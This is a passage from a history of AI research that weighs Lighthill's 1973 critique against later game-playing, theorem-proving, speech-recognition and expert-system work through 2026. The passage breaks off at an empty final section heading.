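The solution was for programs to learn the heuristics. This idea was older than Lighthill's report. In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM had described a draughts program that adjusted its own scoring formula. Lighthill wrote only that learning programs were "not considered applicable to computer chess at present". DeepMind's AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. One proposed promising moves, which reduced *b*, and the other estimated who would win, which reduced *d*. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go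 players, 4–1. Nobody had written its heuristics down, but they still partly fitted Lighthill's definition of a heuristic as stored human experience, because AlphaGo had first learned to propose moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did not. It received the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games. For any position, its single network gives a probability *P* for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program then searches by repeatedly following the move with the highest value of

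Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, n is how often it has tried the move, N is how often it has visited the position, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. An untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 5, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.01. So the search concentrates on a few moves but never rules out the others, because their bonus keeps rising as N grows.

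When the search ends, how often it tried each move is usually a better guide than the network's initial prediction. AlphaZero plays itself using these improved choices, then adjusts its weights so that the network predicts both the choices and the winner of the game. The updated network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero started with random play. After nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, even though it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. In 2024 Stockfish's developers removed the last of its hand-written scoring formula and relied on a neural network instead.

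This is the most direct evidence against Lighthill's premise that heuristics must come from human experience. It also weakens what he wrote about computing power, because a program that learns can use extra speed to improve its heuristics as well as to search deeper. However, games suit this kind of learning unusually well, because their rules are exact, a machine can easily play millions of them, and every game ends with a clear result.

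### Theorem proving

Mathematics shares some of these advantages, because a computer can check a fully formal proof. Lighthill thought general methods had failed most clearly at finding such proofs.

Lighthill expected computers to help mainly by working through the cases a mathematician had left over. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used them this way in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Twenty years later, a general theorem prover called EQP settled a question open since the 1930s, whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) classes both as more or less brute force. EQP's proof still partly answered Lighthill, because it was an original result that relied on general rules for manipulating equations rather than a store of facts about the subject.

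From about 2016, researchers trained neural networks to suggest the next step of a proof. Proof search has no fixed branching factor *b*, since a mathematician may introduce a new object or an intermediate theorem at any point. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a conventional program derived everything it could from a diagram, and when it got stuck, a language model proposed an extra point or line. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the conventional program solved 14 alone, 18 with heuristics written by people, and 25 with the language model. The model learned from about 100 million artificial examples and no human proofs. Later that year AlphaProof, which searched for formal proofs with a method based on AlphaZero's, reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad together with a new version of AlphaGeometry.

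Liu calls this a form of intuition that makes it feasible to do searches that brute force could not finish, but notes that such systems still worked in a narrow space fixed in advance. AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs and a computer scores the results, was similar. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), when mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, it improved slightly on the best known answer to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

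General-purpose models went further in 2026. That August, three mathematicians working with Anthropic's model Claude found a 668-by-668 Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had known whether one of that size existed, and the search is a clear case of combinatorial explosion because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid. They also found examples for the eleven other sizes below 2,000 that were still missing.

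In the same month, Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed to prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole conjecture.

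Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof is about 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have been proved unable to accept a false result, according to the statement in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). There was no readable version. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a conventional paper would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspected most of it was unnecessary.

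The episode fits the theory of NP. Checking the proof was a routine computation, but finding it by trying every possible text would have been hopeless. A fast general method for NP-complete problems would find a proof of any provable statement in time that grew only as a power of the proof's length. Alpöge and Claude did not need such a method because they had to find only one proof.

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication in the same autumn concerned how many steps a computation needs. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to reach 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and the complexity theorist Amir Shpilka soon wrote it up with an explicit algorithm in *Exposition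 of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page paper arguing that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked part of the proof. Lighthill had used the growth of computation as an argument against AI, and an AI system had now found a way to slow that growth for one of the most common calculations.

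### Lighthill's forecasts, scored

Lighthill finished his report in 1972 and looked 25 years ahead, so 1997 is the fair date for judging his forecasts, though he dated only some of them. The entries on handwriting and chess described the state of the art, though readers could easily take "completely out of reach" as a prediction.

| Lighthill's view in 1972 | By 1997 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
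| No general system that learns and handles a large store of knowledge before 2000 | Correct, and still correct in 2000 | Large language models fit the description |
| Handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" | Wrong for digits on cheques; ordinary handwriting was still difficult | Wrong; phones and general-purpose models read handwriting |
| Chess programs play like good amateurs, and masters beat them easily | Out of date; Deep Blue had beaten the world champion | Out of date; no human player can compete |
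| AI breaks up into fields tied to their applications | Partly correct; the specialities had drifted apart, but AI kept its own conferences and textbooks | Largely reversed; similar neural networks serve language, speech, vision and mathematics |
| Programs succeed when they use detailed knowledge of one problem | Correct | Still often true, but general models do many specialised jobs |
| "Negligible hope" of human coordination of hand and eye | Correct | Too pessimistic; in 2019 a robot hand that OpenAI had trained solved a Rubik's cube |
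| Natural language perhaps impractical for any extensive subject | Still plausible | Wrong |

Translation and speech recognition, which Lighthill also judged harshly, followed a similar course. Limited products existed by the 1990s, and much better ones appeared after 2010.

Lighthill's predictions were accurate over the period they covered, and much more so than those of the scientists who had written to him predicting human-scale intelligence in the 1980s. His explanation, the combinatorial explosion, held up less well. If it had been the main obstacle to general systems, they should have remained impossible until somebody found a way around it that worked for every problem. Nobody has, yet general systems arrived after researchers had far more data and computing power for training networks. A shortage of both probably explains the lack of general systems before 2000 better than the explosion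 does.

Lighthill's forecast of a break-up failed for a related reason. He thought methods would become more specialised because knowledge is specialised, but a general method can acquire different kinds of specialised knowledge. AlphaZero, for example, used the same learning procedure to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

### What remains of the argument

Exhaustive search is as hopeless as Lighthill thought. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved draughts in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw, but the calculation ran on and off for 18 years even though the game has only about 5 × 10^20 positions. Nobody has solved chess, and no program is guaranteed to play it correctly.

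Lighthill was also right that programs need a great deal of knowledge about their subject. AlphaZero could generate its own because it had the exact rules of a game. The language models behind the proofs of 2026 had trained on a large amount of human-written mathematics, so human experience was still an important source of their heuristics. But Lighthill wrongly assumed that a person would have to select this knowledge and build it into the program, subject by subject.

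The lack of a guarantee matters in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems its model attempted. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. A few famous successes are therefore weak evidence that a model will solve the next problem someone gives it.

Learned heuristics can also fail badly in situations that were rare in training. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The attacking program learned to let KataGo surround its stones while it slowly encircled KataGo's surrounding group, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games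 against a similar program without help from a computer.

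## Speech recognition, American defence funding and the disputed winter of the 1970s

In 1973 James Lighthill complained that the money spent on speech recognition had been "wholly wasted". John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories executive who had chaired ALPAC, made a similar charge in 1969, in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America headed "Whither Speech Recognition?" ARPA nevertheless began a large speech programme in 1971 and ended it in 1976. Popular histories now count the programme's end as part of a "first AI winter".

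### Pierce's letter

Pierce argued that people recognise speech by catching part of what someone says and guessing the rest from their knowledge of the language and the subject, rather than sound by sound or even word by word. Furui (2015) repeats one of Pierce's examples in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a short history that borrows the letter's title. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Both hear the same sounds, so the difference must come from what they know. Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", which would type whatever anyone said, was "simply impossible" without an intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's.

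This was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's argument about translation, applied to sound. Good evidence for its premise arrived within a few years. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) record a talk by Bill Woods, of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), about people who tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures showing how strong a sound is at each frequency over time. From the picture alone, the readers got about a quarter of the sounds wrong, even though they could name several possibilities. When they could also look up which words fitted their partial reading and consider what would make sense, they identified 96 per cent of the words. In most of the remaining errors, they confused "a" and "the".

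The experiment supported Pierce's claim that the sounds alone are not enough. It did not show how much knowledge a machine would need in addition to the sounds, and Pierce had no argument that the machine must have as much as a person has.

Pierce also criticised how the researchers worked. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce compared people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He thought speech recognition attracted money for the same reason as schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour."

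According to Furui, the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research, which resumed some years later under Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell, so his position may have contributed as much to the halt as his argument did. Liberman writes that Pierce's interventions halted most American research on both translation and speech recognition. That claim is hard to reconcile with ARPA's decision to spend $3 million a year on speech from 1971.

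### ARPA's programme

Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, which Pierce also chaired. According to the National Research Council, Roberts recalled Pierce saying that it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. Woods told the 1975 workshop that the original request also specified noisy surroundings, immediate responses and a three-year deadline. Roberts's advisers, including Allen Newell, replied that this was not feasible but a smaller system had a good chance of success in five years. They proposed a system that would handle 1,000 words on a narrow subject, spoken in a quiet room. ARPA adopted the five-year plan and intended to follow it with another five years of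 work. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon University, BBN, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the System Development Corporation.

The most successful system was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon. Reddy explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* how it grew out of two earlier programs, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Hearsay-I had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which proposed and checked guesses about a sentence. For spoken chess moves, for instance, it used the board position to reject guesses that made no sense. Dragon, built by the doctoral student James Baker, put all its knowledge into one network and calculated which path best matched the sound. It got 51 per cent of sentences wrong on average, compared with 69 per cent for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times more slowly because it considered every path.

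Harpy kept the single network but searched less of it. Before anyone spoke, the program combined three kinds of knowledge into the network: which sentences the grammar allowed, how people pronounce each word, and how sounds change where two words meet. Every path through the network was one way of saying one permitted sentence. When someone spoke, the program cut the speech into short segments and compared each with stored samples of the speaker's sounds. After each segment, it kept the best path so far and others that matched nearly as well, and discarded the rest.

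This method, beam search, is a heuristic for limiting combinatorial explosion. If ten words can follow any word, there are a million possible six-word sentences. A program that keeps the best 50 candidates after each word tests at most 500 continuations at a time, and fewer than 3,000 for the whole sentence. It never has to go back, but it will miss the right sentence if a misleading sound early on pushes it out of the best 50.

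| | Target for 1976 | Harpy's result |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, with slight tuning for each | Five, with tuning |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Task | Narrow, with an artificial grammar | Searching a collection of documents |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computation per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of that |

The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), reports that Harpy got 91 per cent of sentences exactly right. It misunderstood only 5 per cent, which suggests that nearly half of its mistakes in wording did not affect its understanding. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II misunderstood 16 per cent of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26 per cent with a more complex one. BBN's system understood about half of its test sentences, though its grammar allowed a wider range of sentences. SRI and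 the System Development Corporation never tested their joint system.

Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. He was right about the written targets, though five people may not count as "many". But Harpy could recognise only sentences already in its network, and its accuracy depended on tuning it to each speaker. In a separate test on strings of digits, its error rate was 2 per cent with tuning, 7 per cent when 20 people shared one set of stored sounds, and as high as 11 per cent over the telephone.

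### Why ARPA stopped

ARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years. The National Research Council reports that nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and that some researchers and ARPA managers believed the programme had missed its objectives. But J. C. R. Licklider, who had advised Roberts, thought the project met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people.

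Part of the disagreement was about what the researchers had promised. The written targets explicitly allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow task, so Harpy's restrictions were within the agreed terms. Anyone who remembered Roberts's original request, or took the phrase "speech understanding" literally, would have expected much more.

There was also a technical dispute about how hard the test had been. The programme measured difficulty by the average number of words that could come next at each point in the grammar. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls this a "false measure". Suppose a sentence has ten places, nine of which allow only one word, while the tenth allows 100. The average is 10.9 choices, which sounds demanding, but the grammar permits only 100 sentences. Ten places with about 1.58 choices each would permit the same number. IBM's researchers therefore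 used perplexity, defined as

PP = 2^H

where H is the average uncertainty per word in bits. If all 100 sentences are equally likely, H is log₂(100)/10, or 0.66, and the perplexity is 1.58. Jelinek gives ARPA's task a perplexity of 2 and IBM's first test grammar 7. His figure for ARPA is doubtful, because the sample sentences he prints are about naval ships and Harpy's task was about documents. His objection to the average is sound whatever the true figure was.

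These arguments probably did not decide the matter. Major Carlstrom of ARPA opened the workshop in November 1975 by saying that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that the agency would find it hard to continue at the same level. He spoke of the programme ending in another year and asked what other agencies planned to spend. Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated Harpy ten months later. A more impressive result might have changed ARPA's mind, but officials already expected the agency to pull back before the demonstration, so Harpy's scores cannot explain why it did.

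### Recognition by counting words

IBM had shown a machine that recognised single spoken digits at the 1964 World's Fair in New York, and in 1972 it set up a research group on continuous speech. Jelinek recalls that the company feared computers would soon be fast enough for every purpose, so nobody would need better ones. Someone suggested working on speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing power. This reason had little to do with Pierce or ARPA.

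Jelinek's group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recorded sound A, the program looks for the string of words W that makes this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone who says W would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "Two", "too" and "to" sound the same, so the first factor cannot separate them. The second can, because it favours "two ships" over "too ships". Pierce had said that listeners guess from what they know of the language, and the second factor, P(W), gives a machine a crude way to do the same.

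To estimate P(W), the group counted how often each word followed each pair of words in a large collection of text. Many reasonable sequences never occur in any collection, and a probability of zero would prevent the program from ever recognising them. The group therefore mixed the frequencies of three-word sequences, two-word sequences and single words:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

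Here f is a frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose the text never contains "three grey submarines", but "submarines" follows 1 in 100 uses of "grey" and is 1 in every 10,000 words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "submarines" after "three grey" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 0.003. A linguist in the group had offered to "just make a little grammar" instead, but never did. The 5,000-word system that IBM completed in 1984 used counts like these, although users had to pause between words and train it to their own voices.

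Baker, whose Dragon program had used a similar statistical approach, joined IBM with his wife and colleague Janet Baker. At IBM, their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 began selling a program that took ordinary continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The product originated in work ARPA had paid for more than twenty years earlier.

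DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984. This time officials and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. From 1986 Charles Wayne ran a programme in which every group trained on the same recordings and faced the same automatic scoring. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten, and the National Research Council notes that the system may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. But the tests also gave DARPA regular evidence of small improvements, which Liberman thinks sustained funding for decades without a single dramatic product.

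In 1997 machines still recognised speech much less accurately than people, even when sentences were read aloud in quiet conditions. Neural networks replaced most of the older statistical methods after 2010. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their system got 5.9 per cent of words wrong in a standard set of telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. By 2026 phones routinely transcribed dictation, and general-purpose AI models could hold spoken conversations. Speech remained harder to recognise in noisy rooms, when people talked over one another, and in languages with few recordings.

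### What held of Pierce's case

Pierce's criticism of the field's methods was his best point. The quarrel over Harpy's tests was the kind of confusion he had described, and DARPA's later programmes succeeded partly because they treated each new system as a proper experiment. He was also right in 1969 that general-purpose recognition was a long way off.

Pierce was wrong that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence. The dictation programs of 1997 did not understand what they typed. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, groups Pierce with Marvin Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky as critics of simple statistical methods. Chomsky had pointed out that counts of short word sequences miss connections between distant words. In "The man who said that … is arriving today", any number of words can separate "man" from "is". The limitation is real, but Church reports that attempts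 to handle such cases usually broke more sentences than they fixed, because connections between neighbouring words are much more common.

A weaker version of Pierce's claim looks better now. The most accurate recognisers use extensive knowledge of language, learned from enormous collections of speech and text. Like people, they also guess, sometimes badly. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, on recorded interviews and found that about 1 per cent of its transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said.

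Liberman also argues that Pierce was wrong to believe that engineers should wait until scientists understood speech. Engineers made recognition work through many small improvements, and their tools then helped scientists study language.

### Military relevance and SRI's robot

The speech programme ended at a difficult time for all university research that depended on American defence money. The Mansfield Amendment, part of a defence act that became law in November 1969, allowed the Department of Defense to support basic research only if it had "direct and apparent" utility for a specific military function. According to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Congress passed a law in 1973 that explicitly prohibited ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. These restrictions came from Vietnam-era worries about the armed forces' power over universities. They applied however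 promising the research was, so a cut made under them does not show whether AI had reached a limit.

ARPA's managers now had to find military uses for work they had once supported with few questions. *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (Turn, 1974), a RAND Corporation study for the agency, looked for military uses for the speech programme. Roberts had also given AI its own line in the budget, which exposed it to closer scrutiny. The National Research Council concludes that researchers felt constrained, but that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much".

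SRI suffered more. Its robot Shakey, which planned its own routes between rooms and pushed boxes about, had led to lasting work on planning and computer vision. Work on Shakey ended in 1972, when ARPA would not pay for more. Lighthill's report cannot have been the cause, because it did not appear until April 1973. It may have done harm later, when the Department of Defense set up a panel to assess ARPA's AI work and the agency then moved money out of robotics, to which SRI had committed heavily. American researchers disagreed about Lighthill's part in this, and one of them, Saul Amarel, said that the report "didn't affect this country".

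### Was there a winter?

Popular accounts combine these events with the British cuts into a first AI winter, usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Church reproduces one such account, a list from Wikipedia that includes ARPA's frustration with the speech programme and a general cutback in its support for academic AI. Haigh argues that no such winter happened, and that the idea comes more from online summaries than from historical research.

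Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown by about 23 per cent a year in what should have been the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and researchers founded a national association for AI two years later. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

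Haigh suggests that the story of a winter survived because the laboratories with the most to lose also produced most of the people who later gave keynote speeches and wrote memoirs. The explanation is plausible, but it does not make their recollections false. A researcher at SRI who lost a robot project had good reason to remember the decade as bad. Jon Agar, in his study of the Lighthill report, also treats the slowdown in AI research as real, though his evidence is about Britain.

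Membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI was growing but poor evidence about funding, since joining a society costs little and many of SIGART's members worked in other fields. Counts of a phrase in books are even weaker evidence, because critics and science-fiction writers use the phrase too. Recollections from the leading laboratories are better evidence of how hard it was to get a grant, but only at those laboratories, and people there may have compared the 1970s with the unusually generous decade before.

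An AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and belief. The growth of SIGART makes a general loss of belief in the United States very unlikely, but funding did slump in Britain, at SRI and in speech recognition. It is harder to tell whether total American spending on AI also fell, because the National Research Council's yearly figures for federal AI research begin only in 1984, when spending was already rising fast.

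## Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

By 1980 many AI researchers had concluded from earlier disappointments that programs needed far more knowledge. James Lighthill had observed in 1972 that programs succeeded when they used detailed human knowledge of one subject, and expert systems applied this observation commercially. Unlike the earlier episodes, this one began with a mistaken consensus that a technology was ready. Companies and governments spent heavily on it, and when it disappointed them, many lost interest in AI as a whole.

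### Rules and the engine that applies them

An expert system has two main parts. A knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules about one subject, and an inference engine applies them to a particular case. A tiny system for repairing cars might have three rules:

- If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
- If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it.
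- If the battery is flat and no more than five years old, recharge it.

Suppose a mechanic reports a silent engine, dim headlights and a seven-year-old battery. The first rule applies, so the program adds "the battery is flat" to its facts. The second rule then applies, and the program recommends a new battery. This process is called forward chaining. A program can also chain backward, starting from a possible conclusion and asking the user for the facts that would establish it. Either way, it can list the rules it used, so people can check its reasoning.

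MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, worked backward from possible conclusions to the evidence for them and gave each conclusion a strength. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists approved 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations. Their approval rates for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent.

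Results like this encouraged Edward Feigenbaum, who led Stanford's work on expert systems. He held that a program's success depended mainly on the amount and quality of its knowledge. His group removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the inference engine, creating a "shell" that others could fill with rules about another subject. According to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a good professional's decisions. But ten cases of one disease were weak evidence for such a general claim, and no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely.

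### XCON

The computer maker DEC showed that expert systems could be commercially useful. Its customers chose the parts of their computers, and a typical order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components from a list of 420. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out how everything fitted together. DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon succeeded with an expert system that he called R1 and DEC called XCON.

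*R1* (McDermott, 1980) translates some of XCON's rules into English. One rule assigns a disk drive with two ports to two controllers if the drive has no controller and two of the right type are free. On average, three rules could come next at each of about 1,000 steps, which allows about 10^477 sequences. XCON avoided this combinatorial explosion because its rules had conditions specific enough that it could nearly always pick a correct step the first time. It had 772 rules in June 1980. Historians usually give the figure as 480, which counts only the rules about configuring computers.

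DEC tested XCON on 50 orders in late 1979. Six specialists found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began using the program in January 1980. The company later claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

The early history of XCON also contained warnings. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls that a prototype with about 250 rules could already configure simple orders. He thought it had about half the knowledge it needed, but after the specialists corrected its mistakes, it had three times as many rules. Special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Even then, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders between May and December 1980. Wrong or missing rules accounted for about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly one order in six. The rest came from faulty component descriptions, bad input and staff misunderstandings.

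McDermott was surprised by one complaint, that the factory could not use XCON's diagrams for about a fifth of its orders. XCON added any missing parts to an incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the factory assembled whatever it could and asked the customer about the rest. The staff knew this practice so well that nobody had thought to mention it.

McDermott also admitted to some luck. He and a colleague had nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If they had, he thought, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON. The system was good evidence that expert systems could do a well-defined job of the right size, but investors and governments took it as evidence of much more.

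### Japan, DARPA and the start-ups

One founder remembered new expert system companies appearing at a rate of one a week. Feigenbaum co-founded three of them. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and LISP Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run LISP. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the DARPA programme of that name, describes companies luring students out of graduate school with $30,000 salaries.

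Japan's government began its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. It planned to build computers with many processors that would draw logical inferences very quickly and communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan could overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. They called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain responded to the Japanese project with the Alvey programme, and the European Community responded with ESPRIT.

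DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over a decade. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to develop general technology and let uses follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for that. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper built the proposal around three military products: a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders. DARPA's annual spending on AI rose from $14 million to $44 million.

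All three products relied on expert systems, and DARPA expected faster computers to remove the main obstacle. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 rules a second, while DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that ran 12,000 a second. Faster computers would not help anyone write the rules, though. Roland and Shiman report that MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years to write, and at that rate 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. XCON's developers had worked much faster, but they had manuals to copy from.

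The most ambitious project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in about 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan. Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. This was close to the "universal encyclopedia" that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called chimerical in 1960. Lenat estimated that the work would take about 2,000 person-years, after which he expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading.

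### What the critics said

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been attacking the idea behind such projects since 1965. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people understand a situation against a background of bodily skills, habits and shared practices that they have never put into words. Writing this background down as facts would not be enough, he argued, because a program would then need rules for deciding which facts mattered, and further rules for applying those rules.

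The car rules show the difficulty. If the starter motor has failed and the headlights look dim because they are covered in mud, the program will recommend replacing a good battery. A programmer can add "unless the headlights are dirty", but the lights may also look dim because of bright sunshine or a cracked lens. A mechanic handles such cases without memorising a list of exceptions. This is a good argument that people do not work from complete lists of rules, but a weaker one that a program with enough rules must fail at a narrow job. XCON was a counterexample to that second claim.

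Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a Berkeley engineering professor, dealt with this objection in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise what to do from their experience of thousands of cases. When an interviewer asks for their rules, experts recall the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. The brothers therefore expected most expert systems to become competent but not expert. They made an exception for tasks like configuring computers, where even experienced people have to calculate.

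AI researchers knew Dreyfus well. *The Future of AI and its Impact on Society* (Freksa, 1978) lists him on a Berkeley panel with several of them, including Daniel Bobrow of Xerox. Some of their own experience supported him. McDermott wrote that DEC's specialists swore they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the task, but turned out to be wrong. Roland and Shiman call acquiring knowledge long and tedious work, and developers had to repeat it for each new subject.

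Bobrow later helped to explain why expert systems failed so suddenly outside their rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) distinguished programs that reasoned from first principles, which were too slow for real problems, from more practical programs that relied mostly on stored tactics. When no stored tactic suited a case, the practical programs had no deeper understanding to fall back on. As the Defense Media Network puts it, expert systems gave "bizarrely wrong answers" to unusual inputs.

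### The Dark Ages panel

At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation had failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter". The phrase alluded to nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

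McDermott is often credited with predicting the collapse, but he told the audience that he did not think this scenario, "nor even a milder version of it", was very likely. He described it so that researchers would take steps to prevent it.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, came closer to a forecast. As McDermott and colleagues record, he thought press coverage hardly mattered and the danger came from big companies, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. When the groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Department of Defense, and research funding would suffer. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University worried about a belief in the "omnipotence of simple architectures", such as the idea that a system with 30,000 rules, the number in DARPA's plan, would be enough.

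The panellists closest to funding and products were calmer. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI programmes at DARPA, expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but he thought government funding would probably grow. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chance of a repeat at "nil". John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would become better informed rather than abandon the technology. Another questioner asked for successful expert systems other than XCON. McDermott named several but said he did not know how much their owners used them.

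### How the boom ended

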